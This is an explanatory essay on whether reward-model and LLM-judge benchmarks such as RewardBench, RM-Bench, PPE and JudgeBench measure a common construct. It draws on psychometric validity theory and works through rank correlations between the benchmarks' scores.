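# Do reward model benchmarks measure a common construct?

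## Reward models, judges and the benchmarks that grade them

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use that score in two ways. During training, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the reward model typically learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Once the chatbot is running, a developer can also have it write several answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N.

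Like a reward model, a judge evaluates answers, but it gives its verdict in words. It is a language model prompted or further trained to assess one or more answers. The term "oversight model" covers reward models, judges, critics (models that write out what is wrong with an answer) and monitors (models that watch another model for misbehaviour).

The direct way to test a reward model is to train a chatbot with it and evaluate the chatbot. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call that prohibitively expensive. Developers mostly rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers that the builders have already ranked by quality. More than a dozen such benchmarks exist, and they often rank the same models differently.

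*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports percentage scores for eight earlier open reward models (ones whose weights anyone can download) and two general-purpose chatbots acting as judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four of its benchmarks are relevant here. RewardBench has items on chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference uses votes by chatbot users, PPE Correctness uses answers that a program can check, and RMB uses mostly real users' requests, with labels from GPT-4.

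| | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open reward models, lowest to highest | 89.0–95.1 | 59.2–64.2 | 60.6–64.4 | 57.8–70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 70.6 |

All eight reward models beat both chatbots on RewardBench, but both chatbots beat all eight reward models on the other three benchmarks, although Claude's lead on RMB is only 0.1 points. A developer would therefore have chosen a reward model based on RewardBench alone, but a chatbot based on PPE Correctness. Newer models have long since overtaken all ten, but it is still unclear what such scores measure.

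### How one item works

An example in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how a benchmark scores a reward model. The prompt is a question about Schrödinger's cat. The chosen response, meaning the one the builders count as better, correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The rejected response is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores each response separately, giving the correct one 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The item counts as right because the chosen response has the higher score. When a longer version of the wrong answer replaces the short one, it scores 4.66, and the item counts as wrong. Accuracy over the two comparisons is 50%, the average expected from random guessing.

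In general,

accuracy = (number of items where the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one) ÷ (number of items).

The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the result. Most reward models are trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the correct answer scores 0.01 higher than the other, the probability that a person prefers it is 50.2%. If it scores 0.18 lower, the probability is 45.5%. The first counts as a full success and the second as a full failure, so the two outcomes can differ by less than five percentage points.

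A judge usually gets the question and both answers in one prompt and replies with the better one, or with a tie where the prompt allows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two other set-ups, marking a single answer and grading with a reference solution in view. When a judge sees two answers side by side, their order can affect its verdict, a problem that scoring each answer separately avoids. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Benchmark builders handle this problem in different ways.

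### Eight benchmarks and where their labels come from

Much depends on the label source, meaning whatever determines the right response. In MT-Bench, the labels are human votes. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and had 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. They built the set to compare chatbots and to see whether judges could replace people, and other researchers later used the votes to test judges. PPE Preference also uses human votes, but on a larger scale. Frick and colleagues took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply.

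PPE Correctness, the other half of the same work, excludes human preference. Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing tests (general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following), drew 32 answers to each from a single model, and used a program to mark every answer right or wrong. Each set of 32 yields five pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The researchers also track how often the top-scored answer is right as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32.

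Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* in a similar way. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. A reward model that scores at random therefore gets 50%, but a judge that guesses at random each time gets only 25%, because it must be right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0%.

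*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from GPT-4-turbo, which graded 14 models' responses to about 3,200 requests on a five-point scale. The benchmark pairs responses that received different grades. Human annotators who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed with the labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness items and 78.0% of the harmlessness items, so a reward model that matched human opinion perfectly would still score below 100%. RMB also contains best-of-N lists, where a reward model gets credit only if it scores the winner above every loser.

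A benchmark builder can also determine the label by how they construct the pair. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark made for reward models, pairs working code with buggy code, a refusal with a harmful reply, and a strong model's answer with a weak model's. A reward model can get that last kind of pair right by recognising the strong model's style, so in RM-Bench GPT-4o writes both responses for most items. Each response comes in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score covers the comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, as with the longer answer about the cat.

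*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from several sources. Two LLMs have to agree on whether an answer is factually accurate, a program checks whether a response obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, and people verified every mathematics item. Most items have one right response among four. The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

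| Benchmark | Stated aim | Label source | Origin of responses | Format | Items | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | Agreement with human preference in two-turn chat | Votes of 58 labellers | 6 models | Pairs, ties allowed | 80 questions, about 3,000 votes | 33% with ties, 50% without |
| RewardBench (2024) | Basic skill in chat, safety and reasoning | Mostly how the pair came about, with human checks | Many models, some human reference answers | Pairs | 2,985 | 50% |
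| RM-Bench (2024) | Sensitivity to small errors, resistance to style | Planted errors, unit tests and known answers, with human checks | Mostly GPT-4o | Pairs in 3 × 3 styles | 1,327 prompts, 11,943 comparisons | 50% |
| RMB (2024) | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios | GPT-4-turbo grades | 14 models | Pairs and best-of-N lists | Over 18,000 pairs | 50% for pairs, a third or less for lists |
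| PPE Preference (2024) | Agreement with chatbot users | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 20 models | Pairs, tied votes left out | 16,038 | 50% |
| PPE Correctness (2024) | Picking correct answers | Automatic checks | 4 models | Pairs, and best of up to 32 | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | 50% for pairs |
| JudgeBench (2024) | Telling correct from subtly wrong answers | Automatic checks against known answers | GPT-4o | Pairs, in both orders for judges | 350 | 50% for reward models, 25% for a judge guessing afresh each time |
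| RewardBench 2 (2025) | Skill in six domains, with a link to later use | Differs by domain | 20 models and some people | One right among four, Ties apart | 1,865 | 25% outside Ties |

Seven of the eight benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024, and the best models already score near the maximum on about half of them. The clearest case is RewardBench, where the best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* scores 97.8. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had already dropped it in *HelpSteer3-Preference* as "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, citing both saturation and a formatting flaw in its mathematics pairs. The correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could pick the winner from the layout alone. On RM-Bench, the best average in 2024 was about 70, and the leading Skywork model now scores 96.0.

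Judges have caught up as well. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96% on both JudgeBench and RewardBench. Part of the rise on JudgeBench comes from an easier scoring rule that uses a single verdict per pair. GPT-4o scores 67% in these tests, compared with 57% in the original ones. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges score between 79% and 85%. The top score already exceeds the 81% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found among their human labellers, excluding ties, so a perfect score is not a sensible target there.

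The other four left more room for improvement in 2025, when the best Skywork model scored 89.3 on RMB, 87.2 on PPE Correctness, 86.5 on RewardBench 2 and 79.8 on PPE Preference. The field still treats most of this list as standard. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), Wang, He and colleagues test on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but not on the original RewardBench.

### Terms from the theory of testing

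Psychologists have long dealt with tests that rank the same people differently, and their terms are useful here. A construct is a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from test scores. Skill at telling good answers from bad ones would be a construct, if it is in fact a single skill. A trait is a particular quality that a benchmark's builders set out to measure, such as recognising correct mathematics or unsafe answers. The method is how they test it: the label source, the origin of the responses, the format and the scoring.

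Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. A reliable instrument can still be wrong, as a thermometer is if it always reads three degrees too high. Norman and colleagues found judges that were similarly consistent but biased. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), yet it favoured one of the two answer positions by about 69 to 31 when the order should have made no difference.

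If the two thermometers rise and fall together over a month, they show convergent validity, meaning that different tests of the same trait agree. If the barometer follows the thermometers less closely than they follow each other, the instruments show discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different traits agree less than tests of the same trait. But if the barometer and one of the thermometers share an electronic unit whose readings drift upwards as the battery runs down, those two will move together for a reason unrelated to the weather. The drift is method variance, which is variation in scores that comes from the method and not from the trait.

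Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If the thermometers order four days from coldest to warmest and differ only by swapping two neighbouring days, the sum of the squared differences is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The same calculation can compare how two benchmarks rank a set of models.

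### Noise, traits or method

Three things could produce a reversal like the one between RewardBench and the other three benchmarks. The first is noise. Any benchmark is a sample of possible items, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. Claude's 0.1-point lead on RMB could easily vanish with a different sample. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the lead of both chatbots on PPE Preference, which is at least three points over 16,038 votes.

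Or the benchmarks may measure different traits. Refusing dangerous requests, finding a bug and guessing which reply a stranger will like are different skills, and nothing requires the same model to be best at all of them. On this reading the benchmarks do not conflict, and a developer should choose the one that fits the job. But then benchmarks that aim at the same trait ought to agree, and here the Skywork results are awkward. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench both ask for the correct answer to questions with known solutions. GPT-4o beats all eight reward models on the former. On the latter it beats only one, by 59.8 to 59.7. (The 59.8 is a plain average over four subject areas. Tan and colleagues, who count every pair equally, get 56.6 from the same results.)

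The method used to build the pairs may also affect how judges rank. GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench pairs from questions it could not answer consistently, and Tan and colleagues suspected that this would put it at a disadvantage as a judge. To test this, they built a second set of 270 pairs in the same way, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 56.6% and 53.9% on the same two sets. The judges' order reversed even though the trait, format and scoring rule stayed the same. The change of writer may not account for the whole swing, because the second set has a larger share of general knowledge questions and a smaller share of reasoning questions.

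## What it would mean for benchmarks to measure one construct

The two sets of JudgeBench pairs had the same purpose, but it is less clear that most benchmarks share one. Their stated aims range from measuring agreement with chatbot users to measuring sensitivity to small errors, yet developers use all of them to judge how good a reward model is.

### Three meanings of a good reward model

A reward model might be good because it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. It might be good at recognising correct answers, whatever people think of them. Or it might be a useful training signal, so that a chatbot trained on its scores performs well.

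These often coincide, since people like correct answers and developers want chatbots that give them. But suppose a user asks what a jacket cost before a 20% discount brought it down to €80. Answer A treats the percentage as a number of euros, adds 20 to 80, and gets the correct price of €100 by luck. Answer B correctly explains that a 20% discount leaves 80% of the price and says to divide €80 by 0.8, but gets the division wrong and arrives at €110.

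A program that checks the final number would rank A first. Users who don't redo the division might well vote for B, the clearer explanation. Neither order is much use for training. Rewarding A strengthens a rule that fails on another jacket, reduced by 20% to €60, where it gives an original price of €80 instead of €75. Rewarding B strengthens a sound method, but also carelessness about the result. A useful reward model would give both answers low scores, far below a third answer with the right method and number, and the order of A and B would hardly matter.

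The usual accuracy formula can't express that last verdict, because it only counts which response scored higher. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) makes a related criticism of RewardBench 2, that accuracy at picking the best response leaves out calibration, which is whether the size of a score means anything. The Ties section is a partial exception, because the gaps between scores matter there. A reward model's usefulness in training also depends on the chatbot being trained. If the chatbot never produces answers like A, the scores the reward model would give them don't affect training.

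### What makes a score valid

Psychologists disagree about what it takes for a test to measure a construct, and each position would ask something different of a benchmark builder.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) established the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with qualities such as anxiety, for which no single outcome can serve as the standard. They proposed a "nomological network", a set of laws that link the construct to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

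They illustrate this with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know them, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test really measures academic ambition.

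The same reasoning can set rough limits on how much of a score comes from the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. A benchmark builder could apply this to a reward model's preference for long answers. If that preference correlated 0.40 with scores on a test of correctness, at least 16% of the reliable variation in those scores would be unrelated to correctness.

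Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 advice implies that a benchmark's builder should first write down how its scores are expected to relate to other measures. A correctness benchmark should correlate strongly with other correctness benchmarks, less with votes, and hardly at all with a preference for length. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed this advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

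Cronbach and Meehl also describe how psychologists can come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements of their pupils. Later, when a child with a high score struck three teachers as stupid, psychologists trusted the score. Checkable answers could similarly replace human votes as the standard for reward models. But this replacement makes sense only if votes were a rough measure of correctness all along, because if the construct is human preference, a vote for an incorrect answer is not a mistake.

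Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, rather than of the test itself. On this account, "RewardBench is valid" is incomplete because it leaves out what the scores are taken to mean or used for. Evidence can support or undermine a specific interpretation, such as the claim that a high RewardBench score shows that a model recognises correct mathematics.

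Messick names two main threats to such a claim. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow. If the construct includes sound reasoning, a mathematics benchmark that checks only final numbers has this fault, as answer A shows. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects the scores. The boxed final answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs are an example.

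What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, though. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. It could be called irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, a preference for tidy headings contaminates a test of correctness, but it may be part of what a test of user preferences is meant to measure.

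Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this view into a procedure. The tester writes out every inference between the responses and the final claim, and checks whether the evidence supports each one. For a reward model that scores 86.5 on RewardBench 2, one inference is that it would score about the same on new items of the same kind. Another is that the score reflects skill at recognising good answers rather than some shortcut. A third is that training with this model will produce a better chatbot than training with a model that scores 80. Each is more ambitious than the last and needs more support. Kane also argues that validating an interpretation doesn't validate a use built on it, and that rejecting a use doesn't necessarily discredit the interpretation. A benchmark could therefore be a good test of mathematical judgement but a poor way to choose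 a reward model for training.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and validation should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score.

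A benchmark builder would then have to show that reward models score higher because they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Schrödinger's cat item in RM-Bench gives some evidence of what affects scores, since making the wrong answer longer changed the score far more than replacing the correct word did. One item proves little about a whole benchmark, but on this account it is the right kind of evidence, which a table of correlations would not provide.

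Part of the dispute is over the word "validity". Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that it covers two incompatible concerns, namely what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. This distinction is useful for reward models. We can ask whether PPE Correctness measures the recognition of correct answers, and separately whether a developer should use it to choose a training signal. The causal definition covers only the first question, while Messick and Kane require evidence on both.

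### Does quality cause the scores, or do the scores make up the quality?

All this leaves open what kind of thing "reward model quality" is. With a reflective construct, the trait causes the scores. A fever raises the readings of a mouth thermometer and an ear thermometer, so the two readings should rise together. In the simplest model,

score on benchmark i = λᵢ × trait + everything else,

where λᵢ (the "loading") is the strength of the trait's effect on benchmark i. If all quantities are on a standard scale and "everything else" is unrelated from one benchmark to the next, the correlation between two benchmarks is λ₁ × λ₂. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. A low correlation would then mean that the trait has only a weak effect on at least one of the benchmarks.

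A formative construct, by contrast, is made up of its scores. The standard example is the Apgar score for newborn babies. A midwife or doctor gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and the total out of ten shows whether the baby needs help. The five signs often go together because a lack of oxygen affects them all, but the score would be just as useful if they didn't. A baby with a good heart rate and poor breathing is therefore no evidence that the Apgar score is a bad test. Leaving out one of the signs would change what the total means, whereas a doctor with two good thermometers can measure the same fever with either one.

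The overall score on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 looks formative. It averages performance in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and there is no obvious reason why a model that can identify a wrong proof should also be able to identify when a request should be refused. Such a composite needs weights, and changing them can reverse a ranking. Suppose one reward model scores 90 on safety and 60 on mathematics, and another scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, the first leads by 75 to 72.5. If mathematics counts three times as much as safety, the second leads by 73.75 to 67.5. The rankings differ because of the weights rather than measurement error, so adding more items would not make them agree.

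The reflective model is more plausible within a single area. If recognising correct mathematics is a skill, it should raise scores on every test of that skill, and conflicting results from two such tests need an explanation. Correlations are therefore a reasonable way to test whether two mathematics benchmarks share a construct, but they are a poor way to judge whether an overall average is useful.

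Even if a reflective model succeeds, the skill that separates a hundred reward models from each other need not correspond to a component inside any of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of the differences between people doesn't describe causes at work within one person, and the same logic applies to reward models.

Usefulness as a training signal fits neither pattern very well. It is an outcome that a developer can observe by training a chatbot. Benchmarks might predict this outcome without measuring it.

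### One name for two things, two names for one thing

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the construct it measures. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ.

"Human preference" may name different constructs in different benchmarks. In MT-Bench, recruited labellers voted on answers to questions that researchers had written, while in PPE Preference, website visitors voted on answers to their own questions. The problem is worse for "safety" because, as Gehrmann points out, whether a chatbot should refuse a request depends on the application and its owner's policies. Gehrmann calls reward models that enforce different policies "inherently not comparable" and doubts that general-purpose benchmarks are much use for them. This argument is convincing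 for refusals and offensive language, but much less so for mathematics, where the right answer is the same at every company.

Gehrmann mainly examines whether treating reward models and evaluation metrics as separate subjects is a case of the jangle fallacy. Evaluation metrics are programs that score machine-written text, often translations or summaries, so that researchers can monitor how good a system is. Reward models also score text, and the two share faults, such as relying on superficial features. Yet in a sample of up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann found that citations between the fields make up fewer than 10% of the works cited. Almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers are to their own field.

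To see whether the separation matters, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on the hard translation items of RewardBench-M, a multilingual reward model benchmark. The task in each item is to pick which of two translations human raters scored higher. CometKiwi has 550 million parameters, compared with 32 billion for Aya Expanse, one of the two best models from the original tests.

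| Accuracy, % | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The old metric is six points ahead on translations into Chinese and 18 points behind on translations from Chinese into English. In a second experiment, Gehrmann had large language models judge whether a summary was faithful to its source article. The models' judgments had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with human labels, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on the same kind of data.

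Metrics and reward models have a good deal in common. A metric can do a reward model's job on some items, and "meta-evaluation" in one field is much the same activity as reward model benchmarking in the other. The table still doesn't support treating them as a single construct. If one skill determined the scores in all four columns, the three systems should come in roughly the same order each time, but CometKiwi goes from last to first when the direction of translation changes. Even "translation quality" may be too broad a name. Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods without merging, partly because metrics tend to be specialised while reward models have to score almost anything.

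### The argument from disagreement

The case against a common construct has two premises:

1. Tests of one construct agree on how they rank the same models.
2. Reward model benchmarks do not agree enough.
3. Therefore they do not measure one construct.

Textbooks teach the first premise as a working rule. *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a psychology textbook chapter, states that it makes no sense to claim that a set of questions measures one construct if people's responses to them don't correlate. For the same reason, it states that a new test should correlate with established tests of the same construct.

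This rule fails for formative constructs, as the Apgar score shows, and it can also fail for reflective ones. Random error lowers correlations even when two tests measure the same trait. Cronbach and Meehl mention another exception, which seems to fit reward models: a second attribute that raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. A preference for elaborate style does this in RM-Bench, because the right answer has the more elaborate style in some comparisons and the wrong answer has it in the "hard" ones. Suppose that skill at finding errors has a loading of 0.7 on both kinds of comparison, and that the style preference is unrelated to that skill and has loadings of 0.5 and −0.5. The correlation between the two scores is then 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.24. The same skill accounts for about half the variation in each score, but someone who saw only the correlation might conclude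 that the scores have almost nothing in common.

The second premise doesn't define "enough". The textbook chapter gives 0.80 as the usual threshold for good reliability, but that applies to a test's agreement with itself, and two different tests will normally agree less. Cronbach and Meehl treat correlations of 0.45 to 0.68 as support for their hypothetical anxiety test. The right threshold depends on what the theory of the construct predicts, and hardly anyone has written down such a theory for reward models.

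Agreement also depends on the model population, meaning the reward models or judges that researchers compare. The reversal between RewardBench and PPE Correctness was in the order of two groups, eight trained reward models and two general chatbots. It doesn't show whether the two benchmarks rank the eight reward models in the same order.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is less informative than it looks. Cronbach and Meehl write that when two tests of a supposed construct fail to correlate, the fault may lie with either test or with the construct itself, and the correlation doesn't show which. For example, if one mathematics benchmark measures the intended skill and the other measures sensitivity to boxed answers, the remedy is to repair the second benchmark, not to divide mathematical judgement into two constructs.

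High agreement does not prove a common construct either. In the summary experiment, Gehrmann found that two of the judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time. The human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the judges matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases. Gehrmann infers that the two models respond to similar features in the text. Those features might be signs of a faithful summary, in which case the models could be more consistent than the people, or the models might share a bias.

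Messick therefore counts agreement as evidence for a construct only to the extent that other evidence rules out rival explanations. For general language models, one rival explanation is model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large sample of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. A standard statistical analysis of such scores yields one dominant factor, which Kearns found appears to be largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, though it is easy to interpret as general ability. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so scores on tests of quite different skills are correlated.

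Kearns addressed this with a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a rival method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size. These data concern models that answer questions and apply to reward models only by analogy. But reward models also vary widely in size, so two of their benchmarks could agree closely because size affects scores on both.

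## How far the benchmarks agree in their rankings

Whether two reward model benchmarks agree depends heavily on which models they rank. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with the same models' averages on newer benchmarks. The two generally rise together, but as RewardBench scores go from about 80 to over 90, results on the newer benchmarks may improve, get worse or stay about the same. Liu and colleagues also correlated seven benchmarks with one another and describe the correlations as weak. They used Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves, not just their order.

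Two models from their appendix show how a gain on RewardBench can fail to carry over to other benchmarks. QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 scores 93.1 on RewardBench, 8.4 points more than FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, but its average on the other six benchmarks is slightly lower (64.1 against 64.6). It scores 7.8 points higher than FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM on RewardBench 2 and 9.1 points lower on RMB.

### Eight reward models on seven benchmarks

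The opening comparison of eight reward models with two chatbots did not show whether RewardBench and PPE Correctness rank the reward models alike. The table below gives the ranks and squared differences needed for Spearman's formula.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Rank | PPE Correctness | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 1 | 64.4 | 1 | 0 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 2 | 63.9 | 3 | 1 |
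| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 3 | 61.9 | 7 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 4 | 63.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 5 | 62.5 | 6 | 1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 6 | 60.6 | 8 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 7 | 63.0 | 5 | 4 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 8 | 64.1 | 2 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 62, so the correlation is

1 − (6 × 62) ÷ (8 × 63) = 1 − 372 ÷ 504 = 0.26.

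The correlation is weak, and one model accounts for more than half of the disagreement. OffsetBias, a model trained on data meant to remove common biases, ranks last on RewardBench and second on PPE Correctness. The correlation among the other seven models is 0.64.

The matrix below shows the results of the same calculation for every pair of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues published the scores it is based on, but not the matrix.

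| | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | RMB | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| RewardBench 2 | | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| PPE Preference | | | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| RMB | | | | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| PPE Correctness | | | | | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | | | | | | 0.57 |

RewardBench, RewardBench 2, PPE Preference and RMB rank the eight models similarly, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. PPE Correctness and RM-Bench also agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Correlations between the two groups are much lower, from −0.02 to 0.37. JudgeBench has moderate to high correlations with the other six benchmarks, from 0.43 to 0.79.

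There are two reasons to doubt that one group measures what people like and the other measures correctness. JudgeBench tests for correct answers but agrees better with PPE Preference than with PPE Correctness. The more basic reason is that the pattern doesn't hold for a different set of models.

### The same benchmarks with other models

Liu and colleagues' appendix lists 24 older open reward models, including these eight. It also has scores for their own new models, six of which are built on small language models (Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion). The table shows how six of the correlations change from one set of models to another. The last column gives Pearson correlations from Malik and colleagues, who compared 17 reward models they had trained themselves. The other columns give rank correlations calculated from the Skywork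 scores.

| Pair of benchmarks | 8 older models | 24 older models | 6 new Skywork models | 8 older and 6 new | 17 models by Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench and RMB | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.15 | not tested |
| RewardBench and PPE Preference | 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| RewardBench and PPE Correctness | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.94 | −0.11 | 0.97 |
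| PPE Preference and PPE Correctness | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| PPE Correctness and RM-Bench | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

RewardBench and RMB agree more closely than any other pair in the matrix, but their correlation falls to 0.04 when the comparison includes the other 16 older models, for a total of 24. Two of the added models rank very differently on the two benchmarks. Starling-RM-34B has the lowest RewardBench score and the highest RMB score, while QRM-Gemma-2-27B comes third on RewardBench and last on RMB. QRM-Gemma explains only part of the drop, since leaving it out would raise the correlation only to 0.15.

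The benchmarks agree much more closely on the six new Skywork models. Five of the seven put them in the same order, PPE Correctness swaps only the last two, and only JudgeBench gives a clearly different order. But all six models were trained on the same 26 million pairs of answers, and within each base family the larger model nearly always scores higher. The agreement may therefore show little more than that most benchmarks rank larger models above smaller ones.

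RewardBench and PPE Correctness have a positive correlation among the eight old models (0.26) and among the six new ones (0.94), but a slightly negative one among all 14 (−0.11). This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because the two benchmarks rank the new models differently relative to the old ones. All six new models beat all eight old ones on PPE Correctness, but on RewardBench they are scattered among the old ones, and the smallest new model comes last.

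Agreement between PPE Preference and PPE Correctness instead rises from 0.25 to 0.86 when the new models are added. Most of the increase comes from one company's new models, which improved on both tests and lead on both. It is therefore little evidence of whether the two tests would agree on a pair of models from the same generation.

Even the negative correlation depends on which models are included. Two more Skywork models, both based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, take the first two places on both RewardBench and PPE Correctness. Adding them brings the correlation back to 0.26, the same value as for the eight old models.

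Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 among five evaluations, whereas the Skywork analysis found weak ones. A difference in the spread of model quality probably explains part of this gap. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, while the eight older models all score within four points of each other on PPE Correctness.

Suppose that each model's score on a benchmark is the sum of a common skill and an unrelated part that is specific to the benchmark. If the skill has a standard deviation of s points across the models and the specific part has a standard deviation of e points on both benchmarks, the correlation between the two is

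s² ÷ (s² + e²).

With s = 2 and e = 2, this is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. In a more varied set of models with s = 6, it is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.9. The benchmarks are the same, but the differences in skill are now large enough to outweigh everything else. Both figures are equally correct, but 0.9 is relevant to a developer who wants to weed out poor reward models, and 0.5 to one who is choosing between several good ones.

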